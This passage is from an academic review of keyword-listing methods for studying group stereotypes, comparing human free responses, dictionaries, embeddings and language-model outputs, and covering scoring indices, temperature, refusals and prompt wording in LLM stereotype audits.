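| Ability | 16–18% | 20% |
| Sociability | 12–16% | 15% |
| Beliefs | 4–7% | 12% |
| Status | 9–11% | 11% |
| Assertiveness | 13–14% | 11% |
| Morality | 15–19% | 8% |

Respondents assigned about half as many words to Morality as the dictionaries did, and Morality fell from near the top of the ranking to last place. They assigned more words to Beliefs than the dictionaries did. 23% of their words fitted none of the options, partly because the list did not include topics such as Appearance.

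Nicolas and colleagues see the result for Morality as a sign that a fixed list of options changes how people answer, even when they are classifying words they chose freely. There are other possible reasons. Respondents had to pick one category per word, whereas the dictionaries could count a word such as "mean" under both Sociability and Morality. The Morality options were also narrow. Someone who wrote "greedy", a common word that the dictionaries assign to Morality, may not think it means "untrustworthy". The dictionary, with more than 2,000 words, may also be too broad. The study cannot separate these explanations, so claims that people think about groups mainly in moral terms depend on whether respondents or dictionaries classify the words.

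Respondents also rated their own words more positively than the dictionaries did. In their coding, the average direction was 0.17 for Sociability and −0.03 for Morality. In Studies 1 and 2, the dictionaries gave slightly negative averages for Sociability, and between −0.21 and −0.27 for Morality. People may not like to admit that they have called someone immoral, or the dictionaries may count some harmless words as insults.

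### Scores that use the order of the words

None of the four basic scores depends on the order in which people list their words. Anthropologists, who have long asked people to list things such as the plants or illnesses they know, often use a score that takes order into account. *AnthroTools* (Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane, 2017) presents software for calculating it. If a person lists *n* items, the salience of the item in place *k* is (*n* + 1 − *k*) ÷ *n*. With three items, the first gets 1, the second 0.67 and the third 0.33. Smith's S is an item's average salience over all respondents, with 0 for anyone who did not mention it.

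Suppose four people describe nurses:

| Respondent | First word (1) | Second word (0.67) | Third word (0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | caring | skilled | tired |
| B | caring | female | tired |
| C | skilled | caring | tired |
| D | busy | kind | tired |

"Caring" scores (1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.67. "Skilled" scores (0.67 + 0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.42. "Tired" scores only 0.33, although it is the only word everyone wrote.

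Whether "skilled" should rank above "tired" depends on what the researcher wants to know, and readers can't see that choice in a single score. *Two Indices Are Better than One* (2021) recommends plotting frequency and average position on separate axes, because the two are imperfectly correlated. In *Studies in Word Listing* (1972), Brown had 200 Scottish students list members of 28 categories. In every category, the items that more students named also tended to come earlier, but frequencies were more consistent than positions between two halves of the students, so adding position to a score can add noise.

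One list can contain several words on the same dimension, so using this index for dimensions instead of single words requires a rule for combining their saliences. In "friendly, religious, liberal", the two Beliefs words have saliences of 0.67 and 0.33. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane's software can keep the higher value, average the two or add them. Beliefs then scores 0.67, 0.5 or 1, respectively, while Sociability scores 1. By representativeness alone, Beliefs was twice as prominent as Sociability.

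The scores also depend on the length of the list, since third place is worth 0.33 in a list of three and 0.67 in a list of six. Like any average, Smith's S is uncertain when few people have answered. Major-Smith and Purzycki's *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores* shows how to estimate this uncertainty, for example by bootstrapping, in which software draws many new samples from the existing respondents and recalculates the score each time to see how much it varies. Bootstrapping would also suit representativeness and direction, especially in studies with fewer than 20 respondents per group.

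### Newer word lists

Mohammad had people rate words directly instead of relying on WordNet. Hundreds of English speakers rated more than 26,000 words from −3 to 3 on two scales, trustworthiness (which corresponds to Morality) and sociability. After careless raters were removed, each word had an average of about eight ratings for sociability and eleven for trust. When Mohammad repeatedly split the ratings into random halves, the scores from the two halves correlated at around 0.95, so the scores are very reliable. They also distinguish slightly unfriendly words from extremely unfriendly ones. The list has since grown to more than 42,000 words and phrases.

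The ratings may not measure only what their names suggest. A word's warmth score is its sociability or trust rating, whichever is further from zero. "Birdbrain" has −1.71 for sociability and −2.62 for trust, so its warmth is −2.62, close to the coldest possible score. But calling people birdbrains attacks their intelligence, not their intentions, so the raters seem to have responded partly to how unpleasant the word is. They also rated many inanimate objects as moderately unsociable. Only 10.5% of the words score as neither warm nor cold, partly because Mohammad left out most words of neutral valence from the start.

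This makes the list better suited to measuring direction than representativeness. Once a researcher knows that a keyword concerns Warmth, the list shows how warm or cold the keyword is. But if nearly 90% of words have some warmth or coldness, the list cannot easily show which keywords are about Warmth. It also has no scores for topics such as Health or Appearance.

### Coding by language models

A language model can read a keyword together with the name of the group, so it could in principle work out that "cold" means something different for homeless people than for bankers. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 this way to rate the answers to their odd comparisons. The best recent evidence on accuracy concerns whole sentences. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) collected 1,633 pairs of a sentence and a target, mostly social media posts about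 politicians, women or religious people. Four to seven people rated each sentence on how much trust, sociability and competence it attributed to the target, using a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers then gave six language models the same task and trained BERTweet, a much smaller model, on part of the ratings.

| | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two halves of the human raters | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
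| GPT-4o: exact match on the seven-point scale | 43% | 44% | 34% |
| GPT-4o: within one point | 91% | 92% | 80% |
| GPT-4o: correct on low, neutral or high | 86% | 80% | 63% |
| BERTweet: correct on low, neutral or high | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| Share of sentences rated low | 58% | 62% | 47% |

The last row shows how often a program would be right if it always answered "low". GPT-4o did much better than that on trust but only modestly better on competence, which was also where the human raters agreed least. The newer GPT-5.2 was slightly better than GPT-4o on sociability and slightly worse on trust. Giving the models worked examples often made them less accurate. The results may not hold for later models.

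The figures from Ayesh and colleagues give only a rough idea of how well a model would code keywords. Many of the posts were sarcastic, which makes them harder to score than keywords in some ways, but a single word offers little context. Ayesh and colleagues also told the models which dimension to rate, whereas scoring a keyword list means first deciding which of 14 dimensions each word is about.

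Scores are harder to interpret when language models both produce the keywords and code them. If the model producing the keywords and the model coding them both learned from similar text to associate "gay" with morality, the former may produce moralising keywords and the latter may find moral content in neutral ones, and researchers could not tell from the scores which had happened. They can check for this by having people code a sample of the same keywords and comparing those codes with the model's separately for each group, since good average agreement could hide errors that affect only a few groups.

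## What keyword lists show about people that rating scales miss

When Americans list words about groups, most of the words concern Warmth or Competence, which rating studies already cover. A sizeable minority concern something else. In their 2022 studies, Nicolas and colleagues could place about 85% of keywords in at least one of 14 dimensions. The four parts of Warmth and Competence (Morality, Sociability, Ability and Assertiveness) were the most common dimensions in both Study 1 and Study 2, and Status came fifth or sixth. Rating studies seldom ask about the topics in this table:

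| Dimension | Example words | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | sad, happy, anxious | 9.3% | 6.4% |
| Appearance | fat, small, attractive | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| Health | healthy, disabled, sick | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Deviance | different, normal, unique | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| Occupation | doctor, police, unemployed | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Social groups | man, Black, old | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Geography | foreign, Mexican, country | 1.2% | 1.5% |
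| Other | daughter, food, science | 2.0% | 2.4% |

These shares add up to just over 30% in each study, although some words count towards more than one dimension. In Study 1, people mentioned emotions about as often as status, and looks more often than politics and religion.

Nicolas and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme of 14 dimensions is one of several possible ones and that researchers could divide the dimensions further. The extra topics also appeared when software grouped the words by their embeddings instead of using the dictionaries. In that analysis, Emotion accounted for 5.7% of answers, Deviance for 5.1%, Health for 4% and Appearance for 3.1%.

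### Favourable and unfavourable topics

People's words about Ability lean slightly positive ("smart", "skillful"), and their words about Morality lean slightly negative ("greedy", "immoral"). On a valence scale from −1 to 1, Ability words averaged 0.14 in Study 1 and 0.11 in Study 2, while Morality words averaged −0.09 and −0.17. Health words were the most negative, though still only mildly so, at −0.22 and −0.20.

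Nicolas and colleagues relate this pattern to research on how people judge individuals. Most people expect others to be honest, so they learn more about someone from a theft than from an honest act. They learn more about Ability from a brilliant performance than from a poor one, since anyone can do badly now and then. If people think about groups in the same way, vices and talents will come to mind more easily than virtues and failings. Rating studies are not designed to find this, because raters must place every group somewhere on the morality scale.

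The Morality dictionary contains more low words than high ones, which may account for part of the pattern. When respondents coded their own words, Morality was about neutral on average, though still the least favourable of the six available dimensions. The contrast with Ability is therefore better supported than the claim that people's moral words are negative overall.

### Similar ratings, different words

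In the best-known result of the 2022 studies, from Study 3, respondents rated both doctors and nurses as very warm and very competent, with little difference between the two groups. But the keywords they listed for doctors were mainly about Competence, while those for nurses were mainly about Warmth. These results are compatible because someone who thinks of doctors as clever will still agree, when asked, that they are kind.

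Nicolas and colleagues found similar contrasts for other groups. Black people and Asian people both received middling ratings, but Warmth was more prominent in the words for Black people and Competence in those for Asian people. Obese people and poor people received some of the lowest ratings on both dimensions. Yet respondents used fewer Warmth and Competence words for them than for other groups, and more words about Appearance, Health and Emotion.

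Homeless people are the case with the clearest practical consequences. The stereotype content model focuses on the perception that they are cold, meaning untrustworthy or ill-intentioned, but respondents wrote far more about emotions, with words such as "sad" and "desperate". A campaign to convince the public that homeless people are trustworthy might therefore address a belief that people hold but seldom think about. In Study 4, respondents gave homeless people the second-highest priority of all groups for psychological counselling, which fits the keywords better than it fits the low Warmth ratings.

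For some groups, the ratings alone would have suggested the main topic of the keywords. Fraser and colleagues converted the ratings from Study 1 to a scale from −1 to 1. Politicians' most extreme score on the six dimensions was −0.60 for Morality, and more than half of the keywords about them concerned Morality. For nurses, the ratings would have suggested a different topic from the keywords. Their highest score was 0.69 for Ability, followed by 0.57 for Sociability and 0.56 for Morality.

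The contrast between doctors and nurses is plausible, but it rests on only about 83 words per group in Study 3. Even if every word were independent of the others, a gap of up to about 15 percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The researchers also picked their examples from 87 groups, which form 3,741 possible pairs, so some striking contrasts would appear by chance alone.

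The result also depends on how researchers code words such as "caring". Fraser and colleagues scored the keywords from Study 1 with embeddings instead of dictionaries, and Ability was the most common of the six dimensions for nurses. Sociability was more common for nurses than for other occupations, and Warmth might still have come first if they had combined Sociability with Morality. But their method also linked "caring" and "tending" to nurses' Ability, which is defensible because nurses are trained to care for patients. Respondents also described nurses as "female", "women" and "girls", so some of the Warmth words may reflect stereotypes about women more than about nursing.

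### What words and ratings each leave out

Fraser and colleagues made the broadest comparison of ratings with people's words. For ten occupations, they compared the ratings from Study 1 with four kinds of text:

- the keywords that the same respondents had listed
- stereotypical sentences that online workers had written for StereoSet, a dataset for testing language models
- statements from ChatGPT about how North Americans see each occupation
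- North American tweets in which an adjective followed a phrase such as "nurses are"

They used embeddings to place each text on six axes. Each axis ran from a word on the rating scales to its opposite, such as from "friendly" to "unfriendly". They then checked whether each source put the ten occupations in the same order as the ratings did.

Scores from every source agreed reasonably well with the ratings on Morality and Status, with rank correlations above 0.5. Agreement on Beliefs was only moderate. On Sociability, the correlation was 0.56 for ChatGPT, 0.43 for StereoSet, and negative for the tweets. During the pandemic, people tweeted that nurses were frustrated and tired, which the method scored as unsociable, and it apparently treated sarcastic tweets calling accountants "super fun" as sincere. With only ten occupations, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant,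 so the difference between 0.43 and 0.56 means little.

Keywords were more useful for showing how groups with similar ratings differed. Scientists, CEOs and nurses were all rated high on Ability, but the keywords related to Ability included "thoughtful" and "careful" for scientists, "savvy" and "cunning" for CEOs, and "hard-working" for nurses. Keywords also contained stereotypes that none of the six scales covered, such as that scientists are male, engineers are awkward and bankers wear suits. These details matter for countering stereotypes. Fraser and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what would contradict the belief that scientists are able and moral, whereas a sociable female scientist clearly contradicts the belief that scientists are awkward men.

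Ratings captured beliefs that people seldom put into words. Of the ten occupations, farmers were rated highest for traditional and conservative beliefs, but only a small proportion of the texts from any source concerned Beliefs. Keyword lists can also miss offensive stereotypes. The claim that bankers are Jewish appeared among the main topics in StereoSet and the tweets, but not in the keywords or ChatGPT's statements. The people who listed keywords may not have thought of it or may have preferred not to write it down.

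### Predicting attitudes

If the topics that come to mind matter, they should help predict how people evaluate a group. In Study 3, respondents rated how society views each group overall, from very negatively to very positively. Nicolas and colleagues expected the Warmth rating to predict this overall rating more strongly when more of a respondent's keywords concerned Warmth. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one variable depends on another.

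The results fitted this expectation, but the effects were small. Among respondents who wrote no Warmth words about a group, a Warmth rating one standard deviation higher was associated with an overall rating 0.34 standard deviations higher. Among those whose three words all concerned Warmth, the difference was 0.43. For Competence, it was 0.18 among respondents who wrote no Competence words and 0.32 among those who wrote three. The interaction coefficients were only 0.03 for Warmth and 0.04 for Competence, and the one for Warmth was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). Chance is a less likely explanation because Study 1 and a repeat of Study 3 showed similar patterns. Still, a researcher who has the ratings gains little accuracy by adding the number of Warmth or Competence words.

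Nicolas and colleagues then tested whether the full content of the keywords would help more. A model that predicted the overall rating from ratings of Warmth, Competence, Beliefs and Status explained 47.5% of the variation (R² = 0.475). Adding the keywords' embeddings, which consist of 512 numbers, raised R² to 0.545. The researchers present this as preliminary evidence that the additional dimensions matter, and note that the increase of 0.07 is larger than a typical effect in social psychology.

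That increase is hard to interpret because adding predictors to a model improves its fit even when they are meaningless. The study had about 2,400 pairs of a respondent and a group, and with that many observations, adding 512 columns of random numbers to an ordinary regression would be expected to raise R² by about 0.11. The researchers used regularised regression, which shrinks the influence of each predictor, so the spurious part of their increase is probably much smaller. Measuring it would require testing the model on respondents whose answers were not used to fit it, and the article does not report such a test.

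Even a real improvement could come from something other than topics such as Health or Appearance. Embeddings also reflect how positive a word is and how closely it relates to Warmth or Competence. Some keywords practically identify the group, so the model could learn how people usually rate that group. Nicolas and colleagues mention that embeddings also capture other features of language, such as whether people use nouns or verbs.

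### Predicting decisions

Study 4 tested specific dimensions. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they would prioritise each group in six situations. Nicolas and colleagues predicted these answers from the share of keywords on a relevant dimension and, where possible, from a rating on the same dimension. The table gives standardised coefficients, with asterisks marking statistical significance.

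| Decision | Dimension | Share of keywords | Rating (item) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Covid vaccination | Health | 0.051* | 0.018 (healthy) |
| Psychological counselling | Emotion | 0.053* | 0.058* (sad) |
| Help to feel included | Deviance | −0.022 | 0.197* (unique) |
| Protection from unfair immigration stops | Geography | 0.054* | −0.060* (American) |
| Protection from bias in face recognition | Appearance | −0.048 | 0.181* (recognisable features) |
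| Protection from bias in hiring | Social groups | −0.043* | no rating |

A coefficient of 0.05 is very small. If a respondent's share of Health words is one standard deviation higher, the priority they give to vaccinating the group is 0.05 standard deviations higher. On its own, a predictor that weak explains about 0.25% of the variation in people's decisions. Most of the keyword coefficients were statistically significant because the study had more than a thousand observations.

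The two largest coefficients, 0.197 and 0.181, are for rating scales. Study 4 therefore supports asking about more topics than Warmth and Competence, but it gives little reason to prefer keywords to ratings for predicting decisions. Competence rarely predicted the decisions once the more specific dimension was in the model. The results for Warmth varied, and in some cases it was the only significant predictor, with an effect several times larger than the specific dimension's.

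The researchers also had some freedom in choosing which results to show. The table includes "sad" and "recognisable features", while "angry" and "physically attractive" were not significant. They had expected Appearance to matter for hiring decisions, but the coefficient they give is for Social groups. A close replication found most of the effects but not all.

Since respondents in Study 4 listed their keywords only after making the decisions, the decisions may also have influenced the keywords.

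### The dispute over which dimensions matter most

Psychologists disagree about whether Warmth and Competence should be the central dimensions. Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016), in *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, proposed the agency-beliefs-communion model as an alternative. Agency means socioeconomic success and overlaps with both Status and Competence, and communion is another name for Warmth.

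The model came from ratings of how similar groups are. The researchers averaged the ratings and drew a map on which similar groups lay close together. One direction on the map corresponded to Agency and another to Beliefs, but none corresponded to Warmth. People saw the groups near the centre, which were average in both Agency and Beliefs, as the warmest.

Supporters of both models later traced the absence of Warmth to averaging across people, which had cancelled out their disagreements. Koch and colleagues asked people in the United States, Germany, South Africa and the Indian state of Tamil Nadu to rate groups in their own country. Raters' agreement about how groups differ accounted for 45% of the variation in ratings of Agency and 37% for Beliefs, but only 12% for Warmth. Personal disagreements about particular groups accounted for 48% of the variation in Warmth ratings. After the researchers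 analysed each person's similarity ratings separately, supporters of the agency-beliefs-communion model accepted that people use Warmth spontaneously, and supporters of the stereotype content model accepted the same for Beliefs.

Free responses support parts of both positions. People bring up politics and religion without prompting, which shows that Beliefs are not just a product of the similarity task. But Beliefs accounted for only 4% of keywords in Study 1, while Sociability and Morality, which make up Warmth, together accounted for about 35%. In Study 2, people took an average of 2.97 seconds to begin typing Beliefs words and 3.07 seconds for Status words, slightly less than for Sociability or Morality words.

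Keyword frequency also measures what people mention, which can differ from what they rely on in the similarity task. A respondent may leave "conservative" out of a description of Republicans because it seems too obvious, but still rely on it when judging how similar Republicans are to hippies. Conversely, people could call most groups "friendly" without using friendliness to tell them apart. Keyword counts therefore cannot show that Beliefs are unimportant to how people mentally organise society.

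The order of importance also depends on what people want to do. Nicolas, Fiske and colleagues (2022) ran five studies with 2,268 participants on what people would want to know about an unfamiliar group (*Relational Versus Structural Goals Prioritize Different Social Information*). Overall, participants prioritized Warmth. They were more interested in Sociability when the group was growing in their neighbourhood, and more interested in Beliefs and Competence when it was growing nationally. Keyword tasks usually don't state a purpose, so respondents may imagine different ones.

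Researchers from both camps have since moved away from a single ranking of dimensions. Yzerbyt, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions of stereotypes about groups*, name six commonly used dimensions (morality, friendliness, ability, assertiveness, status and beliefs) and write that their importance varies with people's goals. Koch, Woitzel and colleagues (2026), in *Group stereotypes*, add that the order also depends on how importance is measured, and that prevalence is only one measure. Keyword lists measure prevalence well and, unlike similarity ratings, can also show how much the six dimensions leave out.

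### Results outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is still limited, although most results of the further study in Spain and Colombia matched the American ones. In *Spontaneous stereotypes*, Caldera and Mosso (2026) applied the method to one group, Southern Italians. They asked 245 Italians aged 18 to 35, including many southerners, for common words that describe people from the south, and told them to report society's beliefs rather than their own. They analysed 821 words from the 204 participants who gave at least two.

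Sociability was the most common dimension (30.2% of words), followed by Morality (25.3%), Ability (22.6%) and Assertiveness (13%). Beliefs (5.2%) and Status (2.9%) were rare. The American studies also found that the parts of Warmth and Competence come up most. Their combined share was lower there, but those studies covered dozens of groups, including some that people describe mainly by their looks or health.

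The keywords for southern Italians were divided on Warmth. People often called them "warm" and "welcoming", but "mafia" was also among the most frequent answers. Separate rating scales were enough to reveal this split. On a scale from 1 to 5, southerners scored 4.45 for Sociability but only 2.72 for Morality, and 2.16 for Ability. A single Warmth score would have averaged Sociability and Morality to about 3.6 and hidden the contrast. The keywords added what people had in mind when they rated Morality low. Southerners described their own group much as other Italians did, but used somewhat fewer words about immorality.

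The study has clear limits. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, translated the answers into English to use the American dictionaries, and coded unmatched words by hand. The most frequent answer, with 92 mentions, was "terrone", a slur for southerners that Caldera and Mosso coded as low Ability because it suggests ignorance. This decision had a large effect because the word makes up about half of all the Ability words. If they had treated it as a name for the group, Ability's share would have fallen from 22.6% to about 11%, behind Assertiveness. They also report that low Ability was the most common theme among the first words people gave, which may depend on the same decision.

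## How a language model is asked for keywords

Researchers who ask a language model for keywords make choices that do not arise when surveying people, such as how random to make the output and what to do when the reply is a warning about stereotypes.

### Early versions

The first studies of chatbots used formats that only partly resembled keyword listing. In *Stereotypes in ChatGPT*, Busker, Choenni and Bargh (2023) gave ChatGPT about 2,300 questions and statements about social groups, each with one word missing, and scored the words it suggested as positive or negative. According to WODC, the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, the study covered nearly 400 groups and suggests that researchers could ask ChatGPT about stereotypes instead of polling people. But a gap in a sentence allows fewer kinds of answer than a blank line. For example, a question that begins "Why are nurses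 so" calls for an adjective, and often a critical one. *Stereotypes in ChatGPT* used six sentence formats and found that the format affected how positive the answers were.

In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024), Leidinger and Rogers borrowed a format from research on search engine autocomplete. They combined 12 question openings, such as "Why do" and "How should", with the names of more than 170 groups, and gave the resulting prompts to seven models.

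Jeoung, Ge and Diesner (2023), in *STEREOMAP*, used a method closer to keyword listing. They asked Google's Bard and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5, for five keywords that describe how Americans see a group. Next they asked for the reasons behind the keywords, and then for ratings of the group on 12 traits, such as "friendly" and "wealthy". In separate requests, they asked for five words describing how people feel about the group and five verbs describing how they behave towards it. They combined the results of ten runs.

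StereoMap asks for keywords before ratings. When a chat model answers all the questions in one conversation, it generates the ratings from text that already includes the keywords. The two may agree partly for that reason, which limits how far each can confirm the other.

### The procedure of Nicolas and Caliskan

Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) developed a five-step procedure for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, and also used it in their taxonomy study of the same year.

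1. **Choose the labels.** The researchers and three assistants searched independently for terms close in meaning to 87 groups. They compiled 1,366 terms, or about 16 per group, including singular and plural forms. "Millionaire", for example, is one of the terms for rich people.
2. **Set the system prompt**, a general instruction that the model receives before the request itself. Theirs included the sentence "Answer how most people in American society would respond."
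3. **Send the request** for each term: "List 50 characteristics that you believe most Americans would think describe [target]." A second sentence asked for single words.
4. **Set the temperature**, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0.
5. **Clean and score the list.** The researchers removed repeated words and warnings about bias, looked up the remaining words in the stereotype dictionaries, and averaged the scores over the list.

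Using many labels makes the results depend less on any one of them, but it also mixes neutral names with slurs, which have different connotations. When the researchers collected keywords from people for comparison, they left out slurs and singular forms, which reduced the list to 484 terms. They then matched the human and model results term by term.

Nicolas and Caliskan use both the system prompt and the request to ask for the view of most Americans. They chose this wording partly because human studies often ask for society's view and partly because ChatGPT returned more warnings when they asked more directly. They also tried a version that didn't mention Americans ("characteristics that you believe describe" the group), and their conclusions stayed the same. But they asked their human respondents a different question, about the characteristics that the respondents themselves "spontaneously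 think about".

Asking for single words makes the answers easier to match with a dictionary. StereoMap allowed two-word keywords, and the dictionaries at first covered only 61% to 68% of each model's answers. Converting words to their basic forms and matching some phrases by hand, such as "risk takers", raised coverage to between 73% and 76%. Even when asked for single words, a model may give phrases, as ChatGPT did in the taxonomy study with "skilled in critical thinking".

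The taxonomy study also covered the chat model Mixtral 8x7B and the base version of Llama 3. For Llama 3, Nicolas and Caliskan reworded the prompt as a sentence to complete. This gave them lists from a model without the safeguards that developers add in chat training. But ChatGPT and Llama 3 also differ in size, developer and training text, and they received different prompts, so researchers cannot attribute every difference between their lists to chat training. The base model mostly failed to answer when asked how positively American society views each group, so Nicolas and Caliskan used the chat version of Llama 3 for that question. The study's keywords and overall ratings for "Llama 3" therefore come from two different models.

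### Temperature and repeated runs

The temperature, *T*, changes the model's probabilities for the next word before the software picks one. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model is about to generate the first keyword for nurses and has only three options:

| Temperature | caring | skilled | tired |
|---|---|---|---|
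| 2 | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0, the software takes the most probable option each time, because it cannot divide by zero. A researcher who repeats the request will get the same or nearly the same list, unless the developer has changed the model. This makes an audit easier to check. But the list does not show how close the alternatives were in probability. In this example, "caring" would come first every time, whether its probability was 50% or 99%.

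In a long list, a temperature of 0 may affect the order of the words more than the selection, because a close runner-up such as "skilled" may well come second. The order still matters because each word influences those after it. A list that begins with "caring" may continue with "kind" and "compassionate", while one that begins with "skilled" may continue with "trained" and "professional".

To measure this variation, researchers have to raise the temperature and repeat the request. Jeoung and colleagues set it to 0.5 for text-davinci-003. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 20 responses at each of four temperatures from two models. It studied how models interpret open-ended stimuli, but the same design would suit keyword listing because it can show whether a word appears at every temperature or only when the output is very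 random.

More runs estimate one model's probabilities more precisely, but they are not a sample of people. If 30% of a model's lists for nurses contain "tired", that does not mean 30% of Americans would write it.

Nicolas and Caliskan had another source of variation because they collected one list for each of about 16 terms per group. Their statistical analyses treat each term as one observation. Differences between these lists show how much the choice of term matters, but not how much the output would vary if the same term were used again. The lists may also overlap heavily, especially those for the singular and plural of the same word.

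### Refusals and missing groups

Sometimes a chat model's reply contains no keywords, only a statement that it cannot help or that stereotypes are harmful. Researchers usually call this a refusal. Refusals do not occur at random, because developers train chat models to avoid answers that could cause offence. Keywords are therefore more likely to be missing for groups targeted by the most sensitive stereotypes.

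In both 2024 studies, ChatGPT returned only warnings for every term in the "Black" category, so Nicolas and Caliskan dropped the category from their ChatGPT results. The ChatGPT data therefore provide no evidence about stereotypes of Black Americans, the group that people named most often when Fiske and colleagues asked which groups society distinguishes. Including the category as an 87th group would change average shares across all groups by at most about one percentage point, if each group counts equally.

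Refusals are harder to notice when a model refuses only some of a group's terms. Nicolas and Caliskan kept a group if the model produced a list for at least one of its terms. If a model lists keywords for polite labels but refuses to do so for slurs, the group's average will reflect only the polite labels. Some terms were missing for a harmless reason. For example, ChatGPT replied that "mahanaya" was not a term commonly used or understood in American society.

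Refusal rates differ greatly between models. In StereoMap, Bard refused nearly every request about "poor Blacks", and "poor Whites", "Mexican" and "Muslims" were also among the ten groups with its highest refusal rates. The highest rate for text-davinci-003 was only 5%, for young people. Researchers who compare two models using only the groups that each one answered for may mistake a difference in the groups for a difference in the stereotypes.

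The wording also affects which groups are missing from the results. Jeoung and colleagues used two sets of questions. Bard's ratings of Asians and Black people appear in the results for the first set but not for the second, which began with the keyword request. In a separate test, when they removed the step-by-step questions, the instructions or both from their prompt, refusals were about five times as common. They chose the full prompt partly for its low refusal rate.

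Leidinger and Rogers treat the refusal rate as one of four measures of how a model handles stereotypes, alongside toxicity, sentiment and regard (how respectfully a text portrays a group). They ran their tests with and without a system prompt about safety, and adding it improved the output. Audit results from a model without a system prompt may therefore not apply to a product that uses one.

Researchers can partly fill the gaps by comparing embeddings. Nicolas and Caliskan also used SBERT, a model that calculates embeddings, to compare each group's name with 27,075 general words. They removed near-synonyms, which had a similarity above 0.7, and took the 50 most similar words that remained. This method requires no answers from a chatbot, so no groups were lost to refusals and the analysis kept all 87. However, it measures which words are similar in meaning to the group's name, and its lists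 resembled people's keywords less closely than ChatGPT's did.

### List length and order

The main studies obtained similar numbers of words for each label, but in very different ways:

| | StereoMap | Nicolas and Caliskan, models | Nicolas and Caliskan, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words requested per list | 5 | 50 | 4 |
| Lists per label | 10 from each model | 1 from each model | about 11 |
| Words per label, if all lists are complete | 50 | 50 | about 44 |

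Ten lists of five words show which words a model tends to produce first, while one list of 50 shows how it continues after the obvious words. The taxonomy study took its human results from earlier surveys that asked for only three words. Those lists show what several respondents think of first, so they are more like StereoMap's design than like the taxonomy study's own model lists.

Nicolas and Caliskan asked models for 50 words to obtain a broad range of associations. The models often gave fewer, and the researchers suggest that the models may have had no more associations. As a result, only the terms with the longest lists have words in the last positions.

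The topics also change as the list goes on. In ChatGPT's answers, 7.8% of first words concerned Sociability, compared with 17.5% of fiftieth words. Words about Morality, Assertiveness and Emotion also became more common, while those about Ability, Status and Beliefs became rarer. People's lists shifted in the same direction, but faster. The odds of a Sociability word rose by a factor of about 2.5 over the whole of ChatGPT's list. If the increase was steady, that is about 2% per word, compared with about 7% in people's lists.

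Nicolas and Caliskan conclude that shorter lists would not meaningfully change the ranking of most dimensions, with the possible exception of Sociability. This exception matters for comparisons with people. Sociability made up 12.5% of ChatGPT's words and 15.7% of the words in the human data. If the researchers had used only ChatGPT's first few words, Sociability's share would have been closer to 8%, and the gap between the model and people would have been more than twice as large.

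Researchers also cannot treat the 50 words as 50 separate pieces of evidence, because the model generates each word based partly on the earlier ones. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which respondents from the same household or school give similar answers. If a list has *n* words and the average correlation between them is *r*, the list carries about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent words. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 words carry as much information as 50 ÷ 5.9, or about 8, independent words. With the same correlation, 83 words that people gave in lists of three carry as much as about 69. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the real value will differ between models and dimensions.

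It would be a serious error to test the difference between doctors and nurses by counting all 100 words from two lists as independent observations. Nicolas and Caliskan avoid the worst form of this error by averaging each list before most of their analyses.

A long list without repeated words gives rare associations the same weight as common ones. If 11 people each write "caring", the word counts 11 times, but in a single list from a model it counts once, and the model must then produce a different word. Researchers can recover some of the information about frequency by collecting many short lists at a temperature above 0 and counting how often each word appears.

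### Wording

Jeoung and colleagues measured how much GPT-3.5's ratings varied between runs and between versions of the prompt. A group's ratings typically varied by 3% to 5% of their average when the wording stayed the same, and by about 9% between the full prompt and the reduced versions. The researchers describe this as high consistency, since even a 9% variation is less than 0.3 points on a rating of 3. Still, ratings varied about twice as much between wordings as between runs, so repeating one prompt many times would make the results look more certain than they are.

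The most systematic evidence on wording comes from a related task. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, asked five openly available chat models to write self-descriptions and social media bios as members of 15 groups, such as Hispanic women. They varied how the prompt assigned the role and how it indicated the group:

- The prompt assigned the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or through an interview in which the person had already stated their race and gender.
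- It indicated the group with an ordinary description, with category labels ("a person of gender 'female'") or only with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez".

The researchers collected 100 responses per group for each combination. They then counted the "marked words", which appear significantly more often in one group's texts than in those for a reference group (White people for race and men for gender). For example, "heritage" was a marked word for Asian and Hispanic women. Names and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in all five models and also reduced the differences between groups. Switching between two phrasings of the same format did not significantly change these differences.

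The prompt format sometimes had a large effect. When the prompt used "Think of" with an ordinary description, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic people in a language other than English, although the whole prompt was in English. With the interview format, the figure was zero. Llama-3.1-8B, however, switched language somewhat more often in the interview format than when the prompt assigned the role directly.

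An auditor wants to find the stereotypes that a model can produce, so a format that produces fewer of them is not necessarily better for an audit. Lutz and colleagues wanted models to portray people fairly. A surname may also reduce stereotypes because the model fails to connect it with the intended group. Lutz and colleagues found that models sometimes took surnames common among Black Americans to belong to people living in France. Nicolas and Caliskan also tested surnames, and the patterns in the resulting keywords did not always match those for the group names.

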